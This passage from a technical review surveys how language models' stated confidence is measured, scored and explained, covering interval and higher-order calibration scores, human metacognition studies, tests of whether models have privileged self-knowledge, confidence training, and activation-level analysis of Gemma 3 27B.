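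Question difficulty is harder to measure. It can be estimated from the share of other models that get the question right, or from an outside model's rating, like the one Bhattacharyya and colleagues used to check their effort ratings. A deployed system usually can't know how other models would do on a new question, so a rating that works only by tracking difficulty may still be useful. The builder should report the result both with and without controlling for difficulty, to distinguish how well the rating predicts correctness overall from what it adds beyond difficulty.

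### Experiments on people

Psychologists have faced the same problem. Sherman and Seth recruited 39 people for their exam experiment and analysed data from 30, after excluding those whose accuracy was unusually low or high. In each "exam", people judged which side of a screen had more dots, and the grades ran from A to D. Each person compared 250 pairs of equally difficult exams and picked the exam in each pair with the better-matching grade.

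AUROC2 was 0.04 higher for the exams people picked than for the others, though the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.025), and the M-ratio was no higher. People also tended to pick exams where they were more confident and more often right, which could explain the difference in AUROC2 even if they weren't judging the grades themselves.

Sherman and Seth suspected that people took a shortcut by picking the exam with the more extreme grade. This strategy makes sense because *c*(1 − *c*) is smallest when confidence is close to 0 or 1. When they kept only pairs in which both grades were B or C, the difference in AUROC2 disappeared. This analysis covered 26 people, since the other four had too few such pairs. A check on pairs with identical grades is less convincing, because the difference was no longer statistically significant but had only fallen from 0.04 to 0.03.

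People still picked the exam with the better match 68% of the time overall, and 60% when both grades were the same. The same-grade comparison is close to the fixed-confidence test above, and its result suggests that people knew something they had not expressed in their grades. Sherman and Seth do not count it as evidence for a separate ability, because people can also improve the match by picking the answer they feel surer about. They could do this even when the grades were identical, since one B can feel much closer to an A than another.

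People also picked the second exam 61% of the time. A model prompted to compare two confidence reports could show a similar bias, so a builder should present each pair in both orders.

#### Judgements about judgements about confidence

Recht and colleagues studied confidence one level higher. Twelve experienced observers, including three of the authors, judged which of two striped patterns had wider stripes and rated their confidence as high or low. After every two trials, they chose which of their two confidence ratings better reflected their performance, and then rated their confidence in that choice. Recht and colleagues call this last rating fourth-order, but it is third-order in the numbering used here.

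Judgements at every level were better than chance. On average, the observers preferred a low-confidence rating to a high-confidence one on 34% of trials, so they weren't just choosing the answer they felt surer about. However, the ideal observer in the paper's analysis would do this too, using only the evidence behind the original answer. It picks the trial where that evidence is further from the cutoff between low and high confidence. A complete guess can be further from the cutoff than an answer that barely received a high rating.

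When Sherman and Seth reanalysed these data, they found much the same pattern as in their own. AUROC2 was 0.05 higher for the chosen trials. With confidence matched, the difference was 0.04 and not statistically significant, but with only 12 people this is weak evidence that there was no difference.

Each extra level is also harder to measure. Recht and colleagues used 800 trials per person, and estimate that measuring one more level as precisely as judgements about confidence would take up to 8,000. A builder probably shouldn't ask a model how reliable its reliability rating is.

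#### Whether a separate system is needed

If a separate system produced the certainty ratings, it would probably add noise of its own. In the dot experiment described at the start of this report, Zheng and colleagues found no extra noise compared with a single four-point confidence scale, and concluded that one system most likely produces both kinds of rating.

This experiment found a large difference in M-ratio that the paired experiments did not, probably because of its design. Selecting for high certainty keeps the two ends of the confidence scale, which separate right answers from wrong ones better than the two middle steps do.

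Zheng and colleagues considered whether people had treated the two ratings as one scale. They think this is unlikely, because the results were the same for people who had not yet seen the four-point version. That is weak evidence, given the wording of the certainty question. They also accept that two systems doing the same calculation would produce the same data, and that their conclusion may not extend beyond perception.

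A builder does not need to settle this, because a second rating from the same system can still add information if the first was too coarse or too noisy. Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto (2023), in *Think twice*, found signs of this when they asked people to rate their confidence in the same answer twice in a row, with the second rating required to differ from the first. In both experiments (17 and 23 people analysed), participants were more accurate on trials where they raised their confidence than on those where they lowered it. Averaging the two ratings also gave a higher meta-d′ than using the first alone. Elosegi and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noise in the second judgement.

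This suggests another comparison for language models, which is to ask for first-order confidence a second time. If a reliability rating improves predictions no more than a repeated confidence report does, second-order confidence isn't needed to explain the improvement.

### Scoring a range

Ranges are easy to score when the answer is a number. The usual method is the interval score, also called the Winkler score:

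interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the true value misses it

α is the share of ranges that may miss, so for a 90% range it is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 for each unit of distance. The table shows the scores for three 90% ranges for the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (1932).

| Range | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 to 1935 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
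| 1928 to 1930 | 2 | 2 | 42 |
| 1800 to 2000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Coverage alone, which counts how many ranges contain the true value, would give the first and last ranges the same score. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark for numerical forecasts, therefore uses the interval score as well. It applies the score to logarithms so that questions with very large answers don't dominate the average.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used both measures on rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They tested small models from that period, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely raised coverage, which for GPT-4o mini was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% ranges and 64% when it asked for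 99% ranges.

Epstein and colleagues then used 500 other questions to correct the ranges. For each question, they measured how far the true value lay outside the model's range, then widened all new ranges by enough to cover the required share of those misses. This cut the interval score for GPT-4o mini's 99% ranges from 238 to 109. The correction fixes average coverage, but it can't show which ranges most needed widening because it widens them all by the same amount.

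#### Why one graded answer is not enough

Suppose a model says there is a 90% probability that its chance of being right lies between 60% and 85%. The graded outcome is either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and both lie outside the range. The interval score is 3.25 if the answer is right and 12.25 if it is wrong, whereas a range from 0% to 100% always scores 1.

The score therefore rewards replies that don't tell the reader how unsure the model is about the chance itself. If the real chance is 80%, the model's range has an expected score of 5.05, much worse than the useless range's. If the real chance is 97%, the best-scoring reply is a range from 100% to 100%, with an expected score of 0.6.

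A different formula would not solve the problem. Suppose one model is certain that its chance of being right is 50%, and another thinks the chance is either 0% or 100%, with both equally likely. Both models expect to be right half the time. If a score depends only on the reply and the grade, each reply has the same expected score for both models, so the same reply is best for both. Their honest replies are different, so no such score can make the honest reply the single best one for each model.

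In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved a related and stronger result. For broad classes of scores, an honest reply sometimes does strictly worse than another reply. Their conditions cover the main kinds of score that researchers had proposed for training models to report this uncertainty, though not every conceivable score. They attribute the failure to comparing the reply, which describes a probability, directly with an event.

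### Higher-order calibration

Scoring such a range requires more than one outcome. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives a 50% chance for each X-ray in a large set. In one scenario, every X-ray is ambiguous, and doctors would split evenly on each. In the other, half the X-rays clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart.

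With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, both scenarios produce an even mix of yes and no. Two independent opinions per X-ray distinguish the scenarios, because doctors disagree half the time on the ambiguous X-rays and never on the clear ones.

A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the cases where it gives the same report, the true chances have the distribution it reported. For example, when it reports "half of these have a 100% chance and half have 0%", the true chance should be 100% in half of the cases that get this report and 0% in the rest. Ordinary calibration would require only that the event happen in half of those cases overall.

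The same idea works for questions that a model can attempt more than once. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 100 questions, and we collect two fresh attempts at each. The table shows the expected counts for two extreme possibilities.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Variance in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has an 80% success rate | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.64 − 0.80² = 0 |
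| The model always gets 80 questions right and always gets 20 wrong | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 − 0.80² = 0.16 |

A single attempt at each question would give about 80 right answers in both cases. A second attempt lets us estimate the variance, which is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the square of the overall share right. In the first case, an honest range would be narrow and close to 80%. In the second, a model that could not tell the two kinds of question apart should give a very wide range.

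*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a score for models that report a mean *m* and a variance σ². Among cases with the same report, it takes the absolute difference between *m* and the share right, and between *m*² + σ² and the share of pairs that are both right. The score is the sum of these two differences, averaged over all cases. If a model reports a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0 in the second row of the table, its error is 0 + |0.80 − 0.64| = 0.16. Replacing the reported variance with 0.16 corrects this error.

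The method adds a little random noise to the reports to compare nearby values without sorting them into groups. This step may be unnecessary for a prompted model that uses only a few distinct numbers, because its reports already form groups. The error in the estimate then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions.

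Two attempts per case are enough for a mean and a variance, but Ahdritz and colleagues need more for the full shape of the distribution. A stated range has to be turned into a variance or given a definite meaning. The wording "the lowest and highest chance you could defend" leaves unclear how often the true rate should fall inside the range, so a prompt meant for this test should ask for a 90% range.

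#### What repeated attempts measure

Fresh attempts measure how often the model gets the question right, rather than the chance that a particular answer is right. The stored answer "1932" is right every time someone grades it. Ahdritz and colleagues note a similar limit for health outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

When repeated attempts aren't possible or relevant, the range can describe a group of answers instead: "Of your answers to chess questions at this confidence, what share are right? Give a 90% range." The builder can then apply the interval score to the observed share. But this is unfair when the group is small. If the true rate is 75% and the model gives a range of 70% to 80%, the observed share in a group of 25 answers will fall outside that range about half the time. With 400 answers, that happens only about 2% of the time.

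## Testing whether a model's confidence is about itself or about the question

A model's confidence can be useful even if the model has no information about itself. Suppose we ask a model whether it can answer each of 100 questions, 50 about famous bridges and 50 about obscure ones. It says yes to every question about a famous bridge and no to every question about an obscure one, then gets 45 of the famous ones and 15 of the obscure ones right. Its replies have an AUROC2 of 0.81, which is good, but they don't identify the 15 obscure ones it gets right, and anyone who can tell a famous bridge from an obscure one could have given the same replies.

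*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls the subject and format of a question "question-side" information, because different models can share it. Whether a particular model has learned the answer is "model-side" information. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that nobody could recover from the question alone.

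### Comparing a model with outsiders

In the usual test, we grade one model's answers and compare three ways of predicting which are right: the model's own confidence, another model's confidence, and a simple classifier that sees only the question. If the model's own confidence draws on privileged access, it should be the best predictor of the three.

The outsider's ability can distort this comparison. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. When the input included the answer being judged, Qwen's predictions were better than Llama's for both models' answers, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

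Hiding the answers removes that advantage. Llama then predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, although people often cite results like it. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate as either model.

### Twenty models and six sets of questions

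In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting compared a much broader set of 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its own chances of answering a particular question correctly without working out the answer. This ability must go beyond any signal that all models share.

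The six question sets, each with 421 to 1,000 items, covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. For general knowledge, the prompt was "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?" The model gave a brief explanation and then a yes or no. Each model replied once per question, with randomness turned off.

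#### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting treated each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden score with a threshold. One model might answer yes to any question that scores above 40, and another only to those above 70. The two would often disagree, even though they ranked the questions in the same order.

A single shared scale explained 55% of the variation in these hidden scores on general knowledge questions and 48% on academic questions. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on legal questions, where the main scale explained 36% and a separate one explained 31%. The mathematics and programming data did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

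The shared scale tracks real difficulty only loosely. On general knowledge, its correlation with a similar scale built from the models' right and wrong answers was 0.59. Excluding questions on which at least 90% of the models gave the same yes or no, or were all right or all wrong, reduced the correlation to 0.23. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to predict.

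#### Comparing models in pairs

The central test uses questions that one model predicts it can answer and another predicts it can't. If the models have information about themselves, the confident one should be right more often on these questions. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when differences in confidence match differences in performance perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

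The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder mathematics set and 0.072 on the easier one. These values are tiny but larger than chance would produce. A positive τ need not reflect self-knowledge, because a strong model that always answers yes and a weak model that always answers no would together produce one without either model distinguishing between questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the link disappeared on every set except the easier mathematics one.

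That exception came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. Their median τ was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant link. The reasoning models had often solved the problem when the prompt asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting detected this with a rough rule that required at least three of five signs, including numbered steps, mathematical notation and a reply of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test the rule on, but they checked a sample by hand.

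Confidence based on attempting the question can still be useful to a developer, though it may take as much computation as answering. It shows that the model can do mathematics, not that it can assess its own knowledge.

#### Other predictors of the same answers

Moran and Whiting also asked selected models for the same yes-or-no judgement 20 times with randomness turned on. The table compares the AUROC of three predictors of each model's success.

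| Questions | Model | Its own share of yes replies | Average of all models' replies | Question-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Legal contracts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
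| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

In every row, the average of all models' replies predicted a model's success at least about as well as the model's own replies did. The question-only classifier was clearly better only on legal contracts. It used 19 simple features, such as length, reading level and whether the question began with "why", which aren't enough to recognise an obscure topic. Its failure on general knowledge therefore doesn't rule out that the questions contain information that predicts success.

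A classifier that also saw the model's written explanation of its yes-or-no reply did better than the reply itself on the academic, legal and easier mathematics questions. The explanations therefore contained useful information that the yes-or-no replies left out.

#### What the result leaves open

When asked for a yes-or-no reply, a model that puts its chances at 60% on one question and 95% on another might say yes to both. If two models differ only within that range, the pairwise test can't detect it. Single replies also add noise, which pushes τ further towards zero.

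The average of all models is also a demanding comparison, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. A model could have some information about itself and still predict less accurately than the average of 20 models. The added-information test from the last section would be fairer, because it would check whether the model's own replies improve a prediction that already uses the average.

Finally, the models gave most of these reports before answering. Moran and Whiting asked some questions afterwards, but those were about whether the model could have succeeded without help it had just received. The result therefore does not cover confidence in a particular written answer. Xiao and colleagues did test this, in their comparison with visible answers, and they also found no advantage for self-assessment.

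### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its reply. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

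Before training, the models were about as accurate as a guess based on the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested all of them on new kinds of prompt.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own replies, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted its own replies better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the difference. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

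Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%).

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the study did not control for how similar the models were. Another model that already behaved like Llama might have predicted Llama much better than GPT-4o did.

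Later comparisons have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how their behaviour would change if a prompt changed, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves, except in one pair of models on one task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Most of the negative results come from small models, so they don't rule out an advantage in larger ones.

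Even a clear advantage at this task would not make a model good at judging whether its answers are true. Binder and colleagues note that truth depends on the world, unlike an answer's second character, which depends only on the model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested correctness more directly, using small classifiers that read models' internal activations. Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a difference. On factual questions that only one of two models got right, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's did. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

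Choosing those questions puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage, because anything it picks up about the other model's success pushes it toward the wrong prediction. The 5% therefore probably overstates the practical benefit. Still, the result suggests that models contain some information about their own factual knowledge, whether or not they can report it.

### Games that do not ask for confidence

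In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports. He borrowed this approach from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial. He tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without reasoning, on science and factual questions.

#### Delegating a question

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on an earlier set of questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the two to get as many questions right as possible. A model with information about its own knowledge should hand the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Ackerman knew which questions those were from an earlier test.

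To control for cues in the question, he adjusted for subject, answer type, question length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also adjusted for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these adjustments, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier correctness was at most 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Decisions correlated more strongly with the uncertainty in the model's earlier answer probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

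The ability had little practical value. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Many models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

Ackerman did not test whether one model's earlier results could predict when another model delegates. Some of the remaining link could therefore come from a shared sense of what is hard for language models, which may differ from what is hard for people. The results show that models act on a signal related to their uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence that the signal is specific to each model.

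#### Avoiding an earlier answer

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. The model succeeds if its new answer differs from the first. Because a new prompt can change the answer by itself, Ackerman also ran a neutral version, telling the model that its response had been lost. A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would have made half of the possible improvement over the neutral version, (60 − 20) / (100 − 20).

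The best models reached about that level. Ackerman then looked for signs of other strategies, such as choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both question sets in ways these strategies could not explain. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to its original second choice 73% of the time.

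But a model doesn't need privileged access to play this way. If it learns that an answer was wrong, it can avoid the option that now looks best, which many other models would probably also have chosen. In a better test, each model would also try to avoid another model's hidden answer, to show whether it avoids its own more often.

### What training changes

If a model already has a usable sense of its own certainty, learning one way to report it might help the model report it in another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). In one task, the model gave a confidence number with its answer. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

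The training targets were based on how often each model's repeated answers agreed. For the number task, the researchers used graded answers to convert agreement into an expected accuracy. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's results on question sets it was not trained on. The number columns show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the choice columns show how often the model chose the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. Chance is 0.5 for both.

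| Training | Number: misconceptions | Number: medicine | Number: law | Choice: misconceptions | Choice: medicine | Choice: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Number only | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Choice only | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Training on one task helped on new subjects but hardly at all on the other task. The one exception was that training on numbers raised the medical score from 0.66 to 0.74 when the researchers scored choices by which question the model got right. Training on both tasks gave the best results for GPT-4.1 mini but did not improve Llama's choices beyond training on choices alone.

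Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two distinct routines instead of two ways to express one signal. That may be right, but a shared signal could still exist if training only improved its connection to one type of reply. Either way, builders can't assume that good confidence numbers mean good comparisons, or that either means good reliability ratings.

#### Training on "Do you know this?"

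In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on trivia. A model answered a question in one conversation and, in another, answered yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the copies that scored best. A copy gets 2 points for a right answer with a yes, 1 point for a no whether its answer is right or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer with a yes.

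Before training, Qwen2.5 3B replied yes for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were about 71% and 31%. The researchers' measure, type-2 d′, is 0 when the yes replies are unrelated to correctness. It rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The other four models scored between 0.89 and 0.94 after training.

The 3B model's accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the training changed the ability that the model was judging. Higher accuracy can't explain all the results, because Qwen2.5 1.5B became slightly less accurate while its type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

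The improvement also carried over to an untrained prompt that told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. The share of questions that the 3B model answered or declined in line with its actual knowledge rose from 60% to 78%. This differs from Steyvers and colleagues' study, where the skill did not transfer to a new format, although saying "I don't know" is fairly close to saying "no".

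### Whether training reveals an ability or installs one

Training could teach a model to report information it already has. It could also teach general rules, such as "models usually get questions about minor sports results wrong", which would work just as well for another model. Better scores after training don't show which of these happened.

Xiao and colleagues found evidence for general rules when they trained Qwen3-8B to predict other models' success. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's success with an AUROC of 0.89 when trained on the records of eight models, and 0.86 when trained on Llama's record alone. Training on eight models provided eight times as many records, but the result still shows that much of what helps predict one model's errors is common to others.

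Park and colleagues have the best evidence that a model's confidence can reflect information specific to that model. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half the facts in a set of invented stories, then trained its yes-or-no confidence replies on ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. A model could score 0.65 by saying yes to 63% of the questions it gets right and 37% of those it gets wrong.

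If the two halves were similar, an outsider could not easily tell from the questions which invented facts the model had learned. The model may have recognised questions from its training without checking whether it could recall the answers, but even that would be information about its own history. The study used one small model and did not test whether another model could make the same predictions.

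Changing a model's behaviour is another way to separate the two explanations, because any facts the model learned about its old behaviour should become outdated. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then trained it to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This suggests that GPT-4o was not relying only on memorised examples.

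Training can also make a model easier to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour made that behaviour more like other models'. Predictions based on the average of other models therefore improved too, without using any information from the trained model. Only a gain in self-prediction beyond that improvement can count as self-knowledge.

In more extreme cases, training can damage the ability the model is supposed to judge. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. When Qwen3-4B was trained on labels alone, it kept only 13% of its original performance in mathematics. When it was trained with reinforcement learning, it kept all of that performance and made much better choices about when to delegate. Any test of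 trained self-assessment should therefore grade new answers from the trained model, not reuse grades from before training.

Training seems to teach models a good deal about which questions are hard in general, and may also help them use some information of their own. Studies that compare a model only with its earlier version cannot measure how much each contributes.

### What a reliability prompt would have to show

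None of these studies asked a model how reliable its confidence was, but the same comparisons would work. As before, the target's answers and first-order confidence stay fixed, and other predictors get the same information.

| Compare the target's rating with | How to get it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's rating | Show it the same question, answer and stated confidence | The target's rating predicts better, and the same holds when the models swap roles |
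| The average rating from several models | Collect one rating from each | The target's rating improves a prediction that already uses the average |
| A question-only classifier | Train it on graded answers from other questions | The target's rating predicts better on new questions |
| A second attempt at the question | Have the target answer again in a new conversation | The rating adds something that agreement between the two answers does not |

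The last comparison guards against a model solving the problem again before rating its confidence, as happened in Moran and Whiting's mathematics set. Its rating may then contain no more information than a second answer. The builder should also record the length of the replies and, where possible, try the prompt with reasoning turned off.

If the rating is meant to predict whether answers are right, these comparisons should again use answers with the same stated confidence, which takes a lot of data. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers at one confidence level, an AUROC2 of 0.60 has a margin of error of nearly 0.06. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 over another model would probably take thousands of graded answers.

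Asking a model to predict whether it would give the same confidence number again may be a better test of privileged access, because the answer depends on the model's own behaviour, as in Binder and colleagues' task. An outside predictor used for comparison should get examples of the target model's past confidence numbers. Otherwise, the target could be more accurate just from having learned that it usually gives 95%.

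A reliability rating that fails these tests can still help find errors. But if another model's ratings work equally well, the builder can use whichever model is cheaper, and should present the rating as an estimate of how risky the question is, without suggesting that the model has examined its own internal state.

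## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

Comparing a model's confidence with outsiders' estimates can show whether it contains information the outsiders lack, but not how the model arrives at the number. In open models, researchers can study this directly. They read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and change some of them to see whether the stated confidence changes.

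### One signal or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, by Fleming and Daw, compares several accounts of how people judge their own decisions. Suppose someone has to press a button to say whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the simplest account, one internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence. If positive signals mean right, a signal of +2 produces a confident "right" and +0.05 a hesitant one. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left". This account therefore allows people to feel unsure, but it can't explain how they often realise that they have just pressed the wrong button.

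In the second-order account, the answer and the confidence depend on separate but related signals. People judge their own answer much as they would judge someone else's. When a person chooses "right" over "left", they combine the evidence from the confidence signal with the fact that a fairly reliable decision-maker chose "right". If the confidence signal strongly favors "left", confidence drops below 50% and the person notices the error. "Second-order" here refers to this mechanism, not to a report on how reliable the confidence is.

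In an intermediate account, evidence keeps accumulating in the original signal after the answer. This later evidence can also reveal errors, so error detection rules out the simplest account but doesn't establish the second-order one. Unlike the other two, the second-order account predicts that making a choice should itself improve confidence ratings. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment that fits this prediction, in which people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after they had decided than before.

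In the simplest account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of its token probabilities. The second-order account adds a separate evaluation of the finished answer. The 50% limit doesn't apply to open-ended questions, because the most likely of many answers might have a probability of only 30%. A model that read off its token probabilities could then correctly state that its answer was probably wrong. If it had picked the most likely answer, however, it still couldn't rate a different one as more likely.

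### Tracing confidence through Gemma 3 27B

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, examines when a model forms its confidence and what that confidence is based on. In the main experiments, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence categories without writing any reasoning. Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

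A model like Gemma has a set of activations for each token in the prompt and updates them through a series of layers (62 in Gemma). Each token can draw on earlier tokens, through a process called attention, but never on later ones. Two places in the prompt turned out to matter. The first is the line break right after the answer, before the request for confidence. The second is the colon at the end, where Gemma produces its confidence. The token after the line break served as a control.

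The researchers first tried steering. They calculated the average difference in activations between the 25 correct answers with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest. Gemma's stated confidence rose when they added this difference at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the colon just before the answer, where Gemma produces the answer's first token.

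Patching tests whether the activations at one place are enough to produce the confidence. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring them at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the control token recovered none. Restoring them at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model's output comes directly from that position.

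Noising is the reverse test. The researchers leave the answer intact and replace the activations at one token with an average over 100 other trials. Doing this at the line break or the final colon partly disrupted Gemma's reports, but doing it at the control token did not.

To test whether the activations at the line break store only the answer, the next experiment swapped them between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence in a high-confidence one, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised its confidence in a low-confidence one. Both changes were larger than when the swapped answers had similar confidence. The activations at the line break therefore carry information about confidence that still affects Gemma's confidence when moved to an unrelated question.

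The last technique, attention blocking, stops one token from attending to another. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to compute its confidence at the colon directly from the answer. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect either, but the more than one hundred tokens between them could have passed the information along. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of the reports.

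The researchers also used blocking to test how much information passes through the line break. When they stopped every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, half of the confidence reports changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 20% changed.

The paper calls this process "cached retrieval". The model assesses its answer as soon as the answer ends, then looks up the result when asked for its confidence. The evidence for this order is good, but it is less certain that the same thing happens in ordinary use, because the prompts began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before. This may have encouraged Gemma to evaluate the answer before the request for confidence came.

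The researchers got broadly similar results with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break affected its confidence, but noising there had no effect. Information about confidence had also built up across the written reasoning, so Magistral's stated confidence probably did not depend on the line break alone. They did not test the effect of slightly rewording a prompt or of telling the model to sound certain or uncertain.

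### More than token probabilities

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. This is strong evidence that the stated confidence is not just a readout of token probabilities. For comparison, the confidence Gemma had given when it first produced the same answers explained 40% of the variation.

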